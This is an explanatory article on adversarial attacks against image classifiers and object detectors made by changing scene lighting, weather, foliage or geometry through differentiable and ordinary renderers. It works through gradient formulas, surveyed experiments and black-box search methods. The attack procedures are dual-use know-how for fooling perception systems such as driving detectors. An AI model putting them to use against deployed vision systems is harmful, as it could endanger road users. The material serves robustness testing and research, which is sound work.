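# Adversarial attacks through renderers: changing lighting, weather and foliage, and the limits set by hand-built renderers

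## How changing a scene differs from changing pixels

An adversarial attack on a vision network deliberately changes the network's input to make its output wrong. Most published attacks alter the pixels of a finished image, but a smaller number alter the scene itself, such as the direction of the sunlight, the cloud cover, the trees along a road or the position of a car. Researchers carry out these scene attacks with a renderer, a program that turns a description of a scene into an image. Some renderers are differentiable, which means they can also compute how each pixel would change if one number in the description changed slightly. An attacker can use this information to work out which change to the scene will cause an error, instead of trying changes one by one.

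### Networks, adversarial examples and pixel attacks

The usual targets are image classifiers and object detectors. A classifier scores every class in a fixed list ("car", "boat", "helmet") and outputs the one with the highest score. A detector also locates objects, giving each one a box, a class and a confidence score, so it can fail in more ways. *RenderBender* (Hull, Wang and colleagues, 2024), a survey of 28 works on attacks and differentiable rendering, lists missed objects, badly placed boxes, duplicate boxes and patches of background marked as objects.

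An adversarial example is an input that an attacker designed to cause such an error. *Motivating the Rules of the Game for Adversarial Example Research* (Gilmer, Adams and colleagues, 2018) adopts this definition, which puts no limit on how large the change may be. NIST (2025), the US standards institute, uses a narrower definition in its taxonomy of attacks on machine learning, where the altered input must resemble the original by some measure of distance. The broader definition suits scene changes better, because a road under heavy cloud looks quite unlike the same road in sunshine, yet the car on it is still a car. A semantic adversarial example is an image that a network gets wrong because somebody changed the scene, while the true label stayed the same.

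Pixel attacks mostly follow one set of rules, which Gilmer and colleagues found in well over fifty papers. The attacker receives an image x with true label y and searches for the change δ that solves

maximise L(x + δ, y), subject to ‖δ‖ ≤ ε.

L is the loss, a number that grows as the network's output moves away from the right answer. The norm ‖δ‖ measures the size of the change, and ε is its upper limit. Under the maximum norm, the limit applies to each pixel separately. If colour values run from 0 to 255 and ε is 8, no value may change by more than 8, though all may change at once. Other norms limit the number of pixels that change, or the sum of the squared changes.

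The bound keeps the change hard to see, and it also made pixel attacks easy to study. If ε is small enough, the true label cannot have changed, so the experimenter can reuse the old label for every attacked image without checking the results. But the bound made the research rely on a poor measure of what people notice. Gilmer and colleagues point out that shifting a whole image sideways by one pixel is a subtle change to a person, but for most images it is a large one in any of these norms.

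A network that withstands bounded pixel changes may have no protection against other changes that look harmless. Gilmer and colleagues tested the best defended classifier of handwritten digits at the time, which had been trained against changes of up to 0.3 per pixel. They altered only the background around each digit, with no limit on the size of the change. The digits stayed perfectly legible, but the network misclassified all of them.

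### From scene to output

*Beyond Pixel Norm-Balls* (Liu, Tao and colleagues, 2018) treats a pixel as a measurement of light that has interacted with the objects in a scene. Pixels therefore do not vary independently in the world. When the sun moves, thousands of them change together in a pattern determined by the shapes and surfaces in the scene. An attack that changes the scene has to follow this pattern, unlike one that changes pixels directly.

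A list of numbers θ, the scene parameters, describes the scene. The renderer R turns these parameters into an image, x = R(θ), and the network F turns the image into an output, y = F(x) = F(R(θ)). The attacker changes θ but not R or F. An attacker who starts from a photograph must first estimate θ from it using a de-renderer, which is usually a trained network.

Hull and colleagues sort what an attacker can change into geometry, texture, pose, illumination and sensors such as the camera. Of the works they surveyed, 15 change texture, 7 geometry, 5 pose, 2 illumination and 1 sensors. The field is small, and little of it deals with lighting. The survey attributes the shortage of lighting attacks to a lack of tools that can realistically control light across a whole scene.

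An attacker who works through the renderer can reach only the images that R can produce, a tiny part of those a pixel attack can reach. But the attacker can change these images much more before they stop looking natural. Liu and colleagues compared the two kinds of change at the same maximum pixel difference, about 0.82, which is most of the available range if pixel values run from 0 to 1. The pixel attack produced obviously corrupted images, while the images with altered lighting or shapes still looked realistic.

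### When are two scenes close?

Semantic robustness is the property that these attacks test. If θ and θ′ describe scenes that are close to each other, then F(R(θ)) and F(R(θ′)) should agree. Written with a distance d and a limit ε:

F(R(θ′)) = F(R(θ)) for every θ′ with d(θ, θ′) ≤ ε.

A classifier's outputs before and after a scene change agree if they are the same. This definition also works for a detector when only the weather changes, but when a car moves, its correct bounding box moves too, so the definition has to allow for that movement.

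The difficulty is in defining d. All pixels share a unit, so one number can limit them all. Scene parameters measure different things, such as distance, angle, brightness and cloud cover, and there is no objective way to say whether turning a car by five degrees is a larger change than moving it by half a metre or replacing a clear sky with an overcast one. Any formula that adds them up depends on weights that somebody chose. Even within one parameter, the effect of a given change varies. Moving the sun a few degrees is barely noticeable at midday but can put half a street in shadow at dusk.

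In *Generating Semantic Adversarial Examples with Differentiable Rendering*, Jain, Wu and colleagues (2019) assume a norm over all the parameters together in their theory, but in their experiments they gave each parameter its own step size: 0.25 for weather, 0.10 for foliage, 0.05 for the colour of the cars, 0.025 for their 3D shape, and 0.01 each for their position and orientation. They settled on these values after three people had independently inspected the resulting images. The weather value has no physical meaning because the parameter is a code inside a learned image generator, not a measure of cloud cover.

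This is a reasonable way to work, but the limits then reflect the judgement of a few viewers and the quirks of one renderer, and they may also differ from one target model to the next. In a second set of experiments, on images of single objects, Jain and colleagues let one of their attacks change the camera pose by up to 1.0 against VGG-16 and up to 3.0 against ResNet-50, both standard classifiers. If the limit marked how far the pose could change without changing the correct answer, it would be the same for both.

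Moving a car in the scene can also make its label wrong. If the car moves noticeably, a detector that correctly finds its new position will score worse against the original box. Jain and colleagues chose step sizes small enough that the original boxes could still be used as the correct answers.

### What the attacker has to know

To compute a harmful change, the attacker needs to know how the loss responds to each scene parameter. This is the product of how the loss responds to each pixel and how each pixel responds to the parameter. The attacker can compute the pixels' response by running a differentiable renderer on his own machine, but computing the loss's response to the pixels requires the network's weights, the numbers it learned in training. NIST calls an attack with full knowledge of the system a white-box attack, and concedes that assuming such knowledge is a very strong assumption.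 The main reason to assume it is to test a system against the worst adversary it could meet.

An attacker without the network's weights can send it many inputs and estimate its behaviour from the outputs, which NIST calls a black-box attack. He can also compute the attack on a different network whose weights he does have, though the result may not transfer to the target. In a gray-box attack, the attacker has partial knowledge of the network, such as its design but not its weights.

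### Attackers and testers

The same search can help an attacker cause a failure or help a tester find failures before they happen. The difference matters a great deal for light and weather. An attacker can repaint a car, park it at an odd angle or set up a lamp, but he can't make fog and can only wait for it.

Jain and colleagues describe semantic adversarial examples as easier to realise in the physical world than pixel changes. This is plausible for the position of a car, but it is true of the sky only in the sense that such skies occur. Only an attacker who can feed images straight into the network could use a rendered sky directly, and that attacker has little reason to, because altering pixels did far more damage in Jain and colleagues' tests.

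Gilmer and colleagues make a similar point about stop signs. In much of the literature, the attacker makes tiny, carefully computed changes to a sign. Knocking the sign over is easier, requires no knowledge of machine learning and always works. Signs also blow over in the wind, so a self-driving car has to cope with missing signs even when there is no attacker. NIST leaves such accidental failures out of its taxonomy because they involve no adversary.

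*3DB* (2021) is a framework for testers that uses photorealistic simulation to diagnose where a vision model fails. One of its design principles is that the weaknesses it finds should hold in the physical world and not depend on artefacts of the simulation. A tester also needs to know how often a harmful scene occurs. A worst-case search does not measure this, because it returns the most damaging sky within the limits even if that sky never occurs. An attacker cares less about frequency. In a dissenting passage of Gilmer and colleagues' paper, co-author Ian Goodfellow argues that for security it matters more whether errors are easy to find, repeatable and common to many networks.

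Most work on adversarial lighting and weather uses the attacker's vocabulary. Its results are usually more informative when read as a tester's.

### Weather as the attack and weather as an obstacle

Some attacks mislead a network by changing the weather. *Distracting Downpour* (2023), which Hull and colleagues cite, adds rain and snow to image sequences to mislead networks that estimate motion. Its search adjusts the particles that cause the errors.

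In the second role, weather is a condition under which some other attack has to work. A harmful pattern painted on a car, for example, has to work in sun, rain and fog, and from many angles. RAUCA (2024), a vehicle camouflage that the same survey describes, accounts for environmental conditions when optimising the paint. NIST notes that an attack on road-sign detectors had to keep working despite changes in distance, angle and lighting. The attacker typically looks for the texture that does the most harm on average across many conditions, none of which has to be harmful in itself.

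The two roles support different conclusions. If a painted car fools a detector in fog, the experiment shows that the paint still works in those conditions. Finding out whether fog alone would fool the detector requires a test with an unpainted car.

### Three ways of counting the damage

Papers report the effect of an attack as a success rate, a drop in accuracy or a drop in mean average precision (mAP). The success rate is the share of the inputs the network got right before the attack that it gets wrong afterwards. The drop in accuracy is the share of all inputs it got right before the attack minus the share it gets right afterwards.

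An attack's success rate and the drop in accuracy it causes can differ widely. If a classifier is right on 90% of images and an attack succeeds on half of those, accuracy falls by 45 points, to 45%. If a weaker classifier is right on 60% of images and an attack succeeds on three quarters of those, accuracy also falls by 45 points, to 15%. (Both examples assume that images the classifier got wrong before the attack stay wrong.) A third figure, common in work on pixel attacks, is the error rate under attack, which also counts the images that were wrong before the attack. It would be 55% in the first case and 85% in the second.

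Detectors need a different measure, because their output on an image with five cars is seldom entirely right or wrong. Mean average precision, or mAP, is a score from 0 to 100. A detection counts as correct if it has the right class and its box overlaps the true box enough. Precision is the share of detections that are correct, and recall is the share of real objects that the detector finds. Average precision combines the two over all confidence thresholds, and mAP is its mean over the classes. The score falls when the detector misses objects, reports ones that aren't there or misplaces its boxes, but you can't tell from the score which of these happened. In one of Jain and colleagues' tests, mAP fell by 28 points while recall barely changed, so the detector was still finding nearly all the cars.

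No formula converts a drop in mAP into a success rate. Even two success rates are comparable only if the attackers had similar freedom to change the input, and there is no agreed way to compare that freedom for scenes. A weak search for adversarial examples also makes a network look more robust than it is. Gilmer and colleagues count 18 proposed defences against pixel attacks that proved less robust than first reported once others attacked them properly. When the attack goes through a renderer, the search may have to stop early for reasons unrelated to the network. Jain and colleagues stopped theirs after six steps against the detector because further steps made the images unintelligible.

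## Computing an attack through a renderer

The renderer and the network run one after the other, so an attacker can differentiate each of them separately and multiply the results.

### From pixel gradient to scene gradient

Backpropagation, the standard procedure for training networks, also computes the gradient ∇ₓL, which lists how the loss L responds to each pixel value in the rendered image x = R(θ). A pixel attack needs nothing more. A scene attack also needs the renderer's Jacobian J, a matrix with one row for each pixel value and one column for each scene parameter. The entry in row i and column j is ∂xᵢ/∂θⱼ, the rate at which pixel value i changes as parameter j changes. The chain rule then gives

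∇_θ L = Jᵀ ∇ₓL,

where Jᵀ is J with its rows and columns swapped. For each parameter, this formula multiplies every pixel's response to the parameter by the loss's response to that pixel, and adds up the products. If a cloud slightly darkens ten thousand pixels, the sum collects all ten thousand effects, and those of opposite sign cancel.

The matrix J can be large. Liu and colleagues describe the lighting of a scene with 147 numbers, 49 for each colour channel. For a colour image of 224 by 224 pixels, a common input size for classifiers, J would then have about 22 million entries. Software normally computes the product Jᵀ∇ₓL directly, without storing J.

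The rule also applies to the longer chain of functions used when the attacker starts from a photograph. Jain and colleagues write the new image as γ(α(β(x), θ)), where the de-renderer β estimates a scene description from the photograph x, α applies the change θ to that description, and γ renders the result. The photograph stays the same during the search, so the attacker needs derivatives only of α and γ.

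If any operation between θ and the loss lacks a usable derivative, the gradient with respect to θ cannot be calculated. Jain and colleagues started from code that normalised and rescaled images in ways that gave no gradient, so they had to write differentiable replacements before they could compute an attack.

### Semantic versions of three pixel attacks

Jain and colleagues describe how to turn a pixel attack into a scene attack. The attacker changes the scene parameters instead of adding noise δ, replaces the noisy image x + δ with a newly rendered one, and computes every gradient with the chain rule. Jain and colleagues applied this method to three well-known attacks.

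The fast gradient sign method (FGSM) uses only the sign of each entry in the gradient. Its iterative version repeats the step

θₖ₊₁ = θₖ + α sign(Jᵀ∇ₓL),

and recomputes both J and ∇ₓL from a fresh image each time. Every parameter with a non-zero gradient moves by exactly α, whether it matters a great deal or hardly at all. After K steps no parameter has moved by more than Kα, so the number of steps also limits the size of the change.

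Projected gradient descent takes the size of the gradient into account and adds an explicit limit:

θₖ₊₁ = Π(θₖ + α Jᵀ∇ₓL).

The projection Π leaves θ unchanged if it is within a distance ε of the starting scene, and otherwise moves it to the nearest point within that distance. Jain and colleagues also assume that the projection keeps the scene physically sensible, for instance by keeping a car on the road. Their second variant takes steps using the sign of the gradient before projecting, as the usual pixel attack does.

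The Carlini-Wagner attack has no fixed limit. It looks for a change π that is both small and harmful, by minimising

‖π‖ + c · f(θ + π), where f = max(Φ_true − max Φ_other, 0).

Φ_true is the classifier's raw score for the correct class, and max Φ_other is the highest score among the other classes. While the correct class is ahead, f is positive and the search moves towards an error. Once another class overtakes it, f is zero and the search only reduces the size of the change. The constant c, which Jain and colleagues set to 0.1, controls the balance between the two aims.

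The formulas above differ from the ones Jain and colleagues printed. For the first two attacks, they define L as the raw score of the correct class but still add its gradient, which would make the classifier more confident in the right answer. Their f becomes zero when one chosen class wins, which suits an attack that forces a particular wrong answer, but their experiments accepted any wrong answer. They also measure π by the sum of its absolute values in the definition and by its Euclidean length in the experimental settings. These are probably slips in the write-up, since the attacks did reduce accuracy.

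All three attacks need a separate step size for each kind of parameter, because gradients depend on units. Suppose an attacker switches a car's position from metres to centimetres but keeps the same step size. The gradient is now a hundred times smaller and each unit is a hundred times shorter, so a gradient step moves the car one ten-thousandth as far. Sign steps reduce the problem but don't remove it, since a step of 0.01 moves the car a centimetre if the units are metres, but a tenth of a millimetre if they are centimetres.

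Jain and colleagues ran each attack against the classifier VGG-16 for five steps. Iterative FGSM moved the camera pose by 0.15 per step and the corner points of the object's surface by 0.002, for maximum totals of 0.75 and 0.01. Gradient descent used factors of 0.20 and 0.01, with limits of 1.0 and 0.05. Against ResNet-50, they tripled the pose settings of all three attacks.

Five steps is a short search compared with that of *MeshAdv* (Xiao, Yang and colleagues, 2018), which attacked networks by deforming 3D objects and also used a penalty in place of a fixed limit. It ran 1,000 steps for each of five penalty weights, chosen by binary search. The two groups' success rates therefore come from searches of very different lengths, as well as from different scenes and networks.

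### A worked example with two pixels

A lighting formula from Kato, Ushiku and Harada (2017), in *Neural 3D Mesh Renderer*, is simple enough to do by hand. A pixel's brightness is the surface's own shade, multiplied by the sum of the ambient light u₀ and a share of the directional light u₁. The share is the cosine of the angle between the light and the direction in which the surface faces. Take two pixels that show grey surfaces of shade 0.8 and 0.4, the first turned towards the light and the second turned away:

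x₁ = 0.8(u₀ + 0.6u₁)

x₂ = 0.4(u₀ − 0.6u₁)

The minus sign makes sense if u₀ is the average light from all sides and u₁ is how much brighter one side of the sky is than that average. The sign would be wrong for a single lamp, which cannot darken a surface behind it.

The "network" computes s = 2x₁ − 3x₂ − 0.5 and is correct while s is positive. The attacker therefore wants to lower s, or equivalently raise the loss L = −s. Both lights start at 0.5, where the pixels are x₁ = 0.64 and x₂ = 0.08, and s = 0.54.

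The score responds to the two pixels at rates of 2 and −3. The pixels respond to u₀ at rates of 0.8 and 0.4, and to u₁ at rates of 0.48 and −0.24. The chain rule gives

∂s/∂u₀ = 0.8 × 2 + 0.4 × (−3) = 0.4

∂s/∂u₁ = 0.48 × 2 + (−0.24) × (−3) = 1.68

Ambient light has little effect on the score because it brightens both pixels, and the resulting changes largely cancel. Both derivatives are positive, so a sign step lowers both lights by the same amount. Lowering them by 0.3 gives pixels of 0.256 and 0.032 and a score of −0.084, so the network is wrong.

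A smaller step would have been enough. Each unit of equal dimming lowers the score by 0.4 + 1.68 = 2.08, so the score reaches zero after a dimming of 0.54/2.08, or about 0.26. This lowers the first pixel's brightness by about 0.33, roughly half its original value. A pixel attack can lower x₁ and raise x₂ separately, so it needs to change each by only 0.54/5 = 0.108.

The score falls fastest when the first pixel gets darker and the second gets brighter. An attacker who can only dim both pixels equally has to make a larger visible change to lower the score by the same amount.

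With separate control of the two lights, he can do better:

| Way of reaching s = 0 | Change in u₀ | Change in u₁ | Largest pixel change |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Equal change in both lights (sign step) | −0.260 | −0.260 | 0.332 |
| Change in proportion to the gradient | −0.072 | −0.304 | 0.204 |
| Change that disturbs the pixels least | +0.068 | −0.338 | 0.108 |

The last row matches the pixel attack exactly because two independent lights can produce any small change in two pixels. Real scenes have far more pixels than parameters, so the renderer can almost never produce the best pixel change. With fewer controls, the attacker usually has to accept a larger visible change. Similarly, Liu and colleagues had more difficulty finding harmful lighting when they limited their search to a sky model with three parameters.

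The table also shows that an attack that keeps θ within a tight limit may still change the image a lot. In the first row, neither light changes by more than 0.26, the smallest maximum change of the three rows, yet the image changes the most.

The score in this example is linear, so one step of the right length is enough. A real network's gradient changes as the image changes, so the attacker has to render again and recompute the gradient after each step.

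### Why hidden surfaces break the calculation

In the example each pixel kept showing the same surface. If an object moves or changes shape, some pixels start to show something else.

Most renderers build objects from triangles. *Differentiable Rendering* (Kato, Beker and colleagues, 2020) explains that, for each pixel, the renderer finds the triangles that cover it, selects the one nearest the camera and computes a colour. The colour calculation is smooth, but the selection is discrete. Suppose a white car is half a pixel away from covering the centre of a black pixel. As the car moves closer, the pixel stays black until the car reaches its centre, then jumps to white. The derivative is zero on both sides of the jump and does not exist at the jump, so the gradient never shows that moving the car would change the pixel.

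*GenDR* (2022) points out that ordinary renderers are already differentiable almost everywhere in the strict mathematical sense, but that this does not make their gradients meaningful.

A better renderer averages the colour over the pixel's whole area. If a white object covers 40% of a black pixel, the pixel's brightness is 0.4, and it rises smoothly as the object moves further in. The true derivative is 1 per pixel width. But the renderer usually estimates the average by testing points in the pixel, each of which is either white or black. A tiny movement changes none of them, so differentiating the estimate gives zero again. *Differentiable Visual Computing* (2019) describes the integral as differentiable but the function inside it as having jumps. Automatic differentiation, which applies the chain rule to each line of a program, misses these jumps.

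Shadows cause the same problem, because a shadow is the part of a surface hidden from the light source. An attack that only makes a lamp brighter or dimmer avoids it, since every pixel responds in proportion and the derivative is easy to compute. But if the attack moves the lamp or the sun, the shadow edges move too, and a renderer that cannot differentiate those edges will leave their effect out of the derivative.

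Trees are an especially hard case. A leafy branch is almost all edges, so when it moves, nearly all the change in the image comes from leaves covering and uncovering what is behind them.

### Ways to get a usable gradient

Liu and colleagues leave out changes of visibility, arguing that an infinitesimally small movement does not cause any. When a point on a surface moves, their renderer differentiates only the effect on shading. The movement tilts the triangles around the point, which makes each one lighter or darker. They also assume matt surfaces, distant lights, a single colour per triangle, no cast shadows, and light that travels straight from source to surface to camera.

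Under these assumptions the derivatives have exact formulas and take little computation. The renderer handled problems with more than 100,000 variables, while OpenDR, an earlier differentiable renderer, ran out of memory above 3,500. An attack normally took fewer than ten steps and a few seconds. The lighting derivatives lose no information at object edges, because changing the light does not change which surface a pixel shows. The shape derivatives can be used to find harmful dents and bumps, but they do not account for changes in an object's outline. Liu and colleagues leave derivatives of visibility to future work and suggest that they would help to create harmful poses.

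The Neural Mesh Renderer by Kato, Ushiku and Harada renders the image normally but uses an invented gradient in the backward pass. For each pixel, it finds how far a corner of a triangle would have to move before the triangle's edge reached the pixel's centre, and how much the pixel would then change. The substitute gradient is that change divided by the distance. If a corner has to move two pixels to turn a black pixel white, the gradient is 0.5 instead of zero. The renderer sets the gradient to zero if the movement would push the pixel in the wrong direction, for example if it can only brighten a pixel that must darken to reduce the loss. It does the same if another object hides the place where the edge would arrive.

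*Soft Rasterizer* (2019) changes the image itself. It spreads each triangle beyond its edges and gives it a weight in nearby pixels, so the renderer doesn't have to select one triangle per pixel. The gradient can then reach hidden triangles and their distance from the camera, which the Neural Mesh Renderer's gradient cannot. The spreading also blurs the image.

An approximate gradient is less of a problem for an attacker than for an engineer who wants to measure something, because the attacker uses it only to decide where to look next and can check each candidate by rendering it and running the network. The Neural Mesh Renderer produces the same images as a standard renderer, so a poor gradient may cause the search to miss a harmful scene but cannot make a harmless one look harmful. If the renderer blurs its images, the attacker has to repeat the check in an ordinary renderer, because the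 blur may have caused the network's error.

*Differentiable Monte Carlo Ray Tracing through Edge Sampling* (Li, Aittala and colleagues, 2018) introduced a renderer, now known as Redner, that computes the missing part of the gradient. Redner is a ray tracer, so it estimates each pixel by following random paths of light through the scene. It splits the gradient into two parts. Inside each surface, where colours vary smoothly, it uses automatic differentiation. For the jumps, it picks random points on the edges of triangles, computes the colour just to either side, and multiplies the difference by the rate at which the edge moves. For the half-covered pixel, the colours are 1 and 0 and the edge moves at the same rate as the object, so this method gives the correct gradient of 1.

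The same procedure works for shadow edges and for light that bounces between surfaces. The estimates are random but correct on average, provided that the scene has no intersecting objects, perfect mirrors or lights of zero size. Computing the gradient took from a second to a minute, about 10 to 20 times as long as rendering the image alone. Kato and colleagues add in their survey that the estimates vary a lot from run to run, because it takes many samples to find and cover all the relevant edges. Jain and colleagues used Redner for their attacks on images of single objects.

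Later methods reduce some of this computation and memory use. One method in the survey changes the variables of the integral so that the jumps stay in place when a parameter changes. This avoids searching for edges but gives only approximate gradients. Another saves memory by sending gradients back along new rays instead of recording the whole calculation. It works well for materials and lights but less well for shapes, because it ignores changes in visibility.

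The attacker can also train a neural network to do the rendering. Every operation in it is differentiable, so edges, shadows and leaves need no special treatment. Jain and colleagues did this for their street scenes, where weather and foliage are codes inside a learned generator. But the gradient describes how the generator's images change, which may differ from how a real street would change. Liu and colleagues object that such a renderer is biased towards its training images and that imperfect training makes its derivatives inaccurate. They also cite an average of 12 minutes per attack for earlier work by Zeng and colleagues that used a rendering network, though that figure reflects one early system more than learned renderers in general.

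An unrealistic image from the generator is a more serious error than a bad gradient in the Neural Mesh Renderer. If the generator produces something that no camera would record, the target network may fail because of that artifact, and rendering the scene again with the same generator will not reveal the problem.

### Searching without gradients

Many good renderers, including most game engines, provide no gradient at all. The attacker can still change a parameter, render again and see what happens to the loss. The finite-difference method does this for one parameter at a time:

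∂L/∂θⱼ ≈ [L(θ + h eⱼ) − L(θ − h eⱼ)] / 2h,

where h is a small step and eⱼ stands for a change in parameter j alone. In the two-pixel example, setting u₁ to 0.6 and then to 0.4 gives scores of 0.708 and 0.372. The difference is 0.336, and dividing by 0.2 gives 1.68, the same value as the chain rule.

Each parameter requires two renderings per step. A sky with three parameters needs six, which is practical. The 147 lighting coefficients of Liu and colleagues would need 294. The surfaces they deformed had more than 10,000 corner points with three coordinates each, so a single gradient would take over 60,000 renderings.

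Choosing h is also difficult. A ray tracer's images contain random noise, which a small h magnifies. If the noise shifts the difference between the two losses by 0.01 and h is 0.001, the estimated derivative is off by 5. A large h averages out the detail, but a large enough h also moves edges across pixel centres, so the estimate includes changes in visibility that automatic differentiation misses. Li and colleagues consider finite differences good enough for simple configurations but not for the full behaviour of light in a scene.

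Zeroth-order search, which uses only values of the loss, can avoid testing every parameter separately. One common method changes all parameters at once in a random direction v, measures the slope along v with two renderings, and multiplies that slope by v to estimate the gradient. In the two-pixel example, the direction (1, 1) has a slope of 2.08 and gives the estimate (2.08, 2.08). The direction (1, −1) has a slope of −1.28 and gives (−1.28, 1.28). Neither estimate is close to the true gradient, and the second has the wrong sign for u₀, but their average, (0.4, 1.68), is exactly right. With hundreds of parameters, the attacker needs many directions before the errors average out.

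REINFORCE, an algorithm that tries random outputs and makes the successful ones more likely, also estimates a gradient without differentiating the renderer. Kato, Ushiku and Harada describe an early use in which researchers trained a network to reconstruct 3D shapes through an ordinary renderer. Kato and his co-authors call their own gradients "presumably more accurate" but give no measurement.

Other methods estimate no gradient at all. The simplest draws random scenes and keeps the most harmful one.

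All of these methods also suit a black-box attack, because they treat the renderer and the network together as one sealed box.

Attackers can also compute an attack in a differentiable renderer and move the result to a more realistic one. Xiao and colleagues deformed objects with the Neural Mesh Renderer and then rendered them in an early version of Mitsuba, a photorealistic renderer that did not yet provide gradients. Nearly all the attacks worked in the Neural Mesh Renderer. About 60% of the objects still caused an error in Mitsuba with the same camera and lighting settings, but the classifiers seldom gave the wrong answer the attack had aimed for.

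When a scene's camera and light settings were unknown, Xiao and colleagues estimated them first. They adjusted a virtual camera until the object's outline matched the image, then a few lights until the brightness matched. During the attack they varied these estimates at random so that the deformed object would not depend on exact values. This worked in the two examples they show, one with a classifier and one with a detector, but two examples are too few to estimate a success rate.

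### What current libraries can differentiate

General-purpose libraries now cover most of these methods, so attackers seldom have to write their own renderer. PyTorch3D, which works with the machine-learning library PyTorch, renders triangle meshes. According to *Accelerating 3D Deep Learning with PyTorch3D* (2020), it computes gradients for the camera, geometry, materials, lights and textures. One component selects the triangles that affect each pixel, and another, the shader, computes the colours. Users can replace the shader, which makes it fairly easy to add a new lighting model.

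Mitsuba 3 is the differentiable successor to the renderer that Xiao and colleagues had to treat as a black box. It simulates the paths of light and can differentiate the result with respect to the camera, shapes, materials, textures, lights and volumes such as smoke or fog. Its basic methods ignore moving edges, and the user has to select a method that needs more computation to include them. If someone changes the sun's position or moves a tree using a basic method, part of the gradient will be missing, and they will get no warning.

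For a driving scene, PyTorch3D is the better fit when the attack needs thousands of quick renderings, and Mitsuba 3 is better when shadows, reflections or fog matter. Neither has a built-in parameter for "rain" or "autumn". Someone has to build the scene and decide which physical quantities such a parameter should change before the chain rule can be used to compute its gradient.

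## Attacks that change only the lighting

A lighting attack leaves the object unchanged, and its gradients are easy to compute as long as no shadow edges move. Three early experiments with such attacks had very different results. Liu and colleagues always fooled a standard classifier when they put no limit on the light. Zeng, Liu and colleagues (2017), in *Adversarial Attacks Beyond the Image Space*, succeeded on between 14% and 49% of their inputs, depending on the network. Jain and colleagues found no effect on accuracy.

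The networks in these experiments date from 2012 to 2017, so the success rates are a poor guide to current systems. The differences between the experiments are more useful, because they suggest what a lighting attack needs in order to work.

### Light as a function of direction

If all light sources are far away, every object in the scene receives the same light, and the attacker only has to specify how much arrives from each direction. The light is then a function u(ω) on a sphere around the scene, where ω is a direction. Liu and colleagues build this function from spherical harmonics, a fixed set of smooth functions on the sphere:

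u(ω) ≈ Σ U_lm Y_lm(ω), with l from 0 to 6 and m from −l to l.

The functions Y_lm never change. The attacker controls their weights U_lm.

The functions come in bands numbered by l, with 2l + 1 functions in each. Band 0 has one function, which is the same in every direction, so its weight sets the average brightness. Each of the three functions in band 1 is bright on one side and dark on the opposite side, along one of the three axes. The ambient and directional lights in the two-pixel example correspond to bands 0 and 1, respectively. Higher bands divide the sphere into more and smaller bright and dark patches. Bands 0 to 6 contain 49 functions, and separate weights for red, green and blue bring the total to 147 weights.

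A matt surface averages the light over the whole half of the sphere that it faces, and light that arrives head-on counts most. For a surface of shade ρ facing in direction n, the result is

brightness = ρ Σ a_l U_lm Y_lm(n).

The factor a_l measures how much of band l survives the averaging. The formulas in the appendix of Liu and colleagues give these values:

| Band | Number of functions | Factor a_l | Size relative to band 0 |
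| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 0 | 1 | π | 1 |
| 1 | 3 | 2π/3 | 0.67 |
| 2 | 5 | π/4 | 0.25 |
| 3 | 7 | 0 | 0 |
| 4 | 9 | −π/24 | 0.04 |
| 5 | 11 | 0 | 0 |
| 6 | 13 | π/64 | 0.02 |

Liu and colleagues' renderer treats every surface as matt, so their attack has far fewer useful parameters than 147. On a matt object, the bright and dark patches in bands 3 and 5 cancel exactly, so 18 of the 49 weights for each colour have no effect. Bands 4 and 6 have very little effect. Almost all of the attacker's influence comes from the nine weights in bands 0 to 2, or 27 over the three colours. Liu and colleagues cite an earlier result that the lowest bands reproduce the brightness of matt surfaces to within about 1%.

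### What smooth light rules out

Liu and colleagues regard the harmonics as a constraint that keeps the light realistic. Everyday light mostly varies gradually with direction, and 49 smooth functions cannot describe an arbitrary pattern of thousands of tiny lamps. An attacker who could set the light from each direction separately might produce such a pattern, at least when the object is shiny enough to reflect it clearly.

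Smooth light can still be very strange. Each colour has its own weights, so the attacker can light an object green from the left and purple from below. The formula also allows negative light from some directions, which no lamp can produce. Complete darkness counts as smooth too. When Liu and colleagues later used the attack in training, they stopped each search after at most 30 steps to avoid extremes such as turning the lights off.

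The harmonics also cannot represent direct sunlight, because seven bands spread the sun's small, intensely bright disc into a glow over a broad part of the sky. This makes little difference to a matt object without cast shadows, since the surface averages the light anyway. It would matter in a street, where direct sun produces sharp shadows and glare.

### How the search changes the light

The search starts from light that other researchers had measured in a eucalyptus grove. Liu and colleagues choose the camera and background so that the classifier recognises the object in this light. They then repeat the update

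U ← U − γ (∂J/∂I)(∂I/∂U),

where I is the image, γ is the step size and J is a cost that falls as the classifier becomes less confident in the correct class. The attacker wants a low cost, so the formula subtracts the gradient. An optional second term in J steers the classifier towards a chosen wrong class.

A pixel's brightness is linear in the lighting weights U_lm, so its derivative with respect to each weight is ρ a_l Y_lm(n). This derivative does not depend on the current light, so ∂I/∂U stays the same throughout the search and only the classifier's gradient changes. The higher bands hardly matter because their a_l is small. Their weights receive small gradients and move slowly, and those movements have little effect on the image.

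To find light that works from several viewpoints, the attacker adds up the gradients for all the cameras before each update.

The target was ResNet-101, a classifier trained on ImageNet, a large collection of photographs in 1,000 classes. In one example it recognised a T-shirt with 86% confidence, but under the adversarial light its top answer was "miniskirt" at 28%, with "T-shirt" at 21%. In another, it recognised a tiger shark with 77% confidence, but under the adversarial light it labelled the shark a tench with 81% confidence.

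Liu and colleagues also found a single light that changed a classifier's label for boots from three viewpoints. The classifier had been at least 98% confident each time, but under this light its labels were "bottle" (15%), "cannon" (20%) and "sleeping bag" (98%). All three count as successful attacks, but a system that ignores labels below, say, 50% confidence would reject the first two and accept the third.

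### A sky with three parameters

An outdoor scene gives the attacker much less freedom, because daylight isn't green and doesn't come from below. Liu and colleagues therefore tried a second version of the attack with the Preetham skylight model, which graphics researchers calibrated with atmospheric data. It computes the light of a daytime sky from two angles that give the sun's position and a number called turbidity. Turbidity is closer to a measure of haze, although Liu and colleagues describe it as cloudiness, and the model does not produce a fully overcast sky.

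To connect the model to the renderer, they express each harmonic weight as a polynomial in the sun's height and the turbidity, with 14 × 8 = 112 fixed coefficients. Changing the sun's compass direction then rotates the whole pattern around the vertical axis. The gradient takes one more use of the chain rule. For the turbidity τ it is

∂J/∂τ = Σ (∂J/∂U_lm)(∂U_lm/∂τ),

and the two sun angles work the same way.

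All the weights now depend on the same three numbers, so the attacker can no longer adjust them independently. Skies that fool the classifier still exist, but Liu and colleagues found them harder to find and attribute this to the small number of parameters. They give no success rate. In their example, the classifier's label for a missile changes from "missile" at 49% confidence to "wing" at 33%, so its confidence was already fairly low before the attack.

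Having only three parameters helps a tester. Trying every combination of 20 values for each takes 8,000 renderings, which is practical without gradients and shows which skies cause errors. The sun's path at a given place and date is known, so the tester can also work out how often the harmful sun positions occur.

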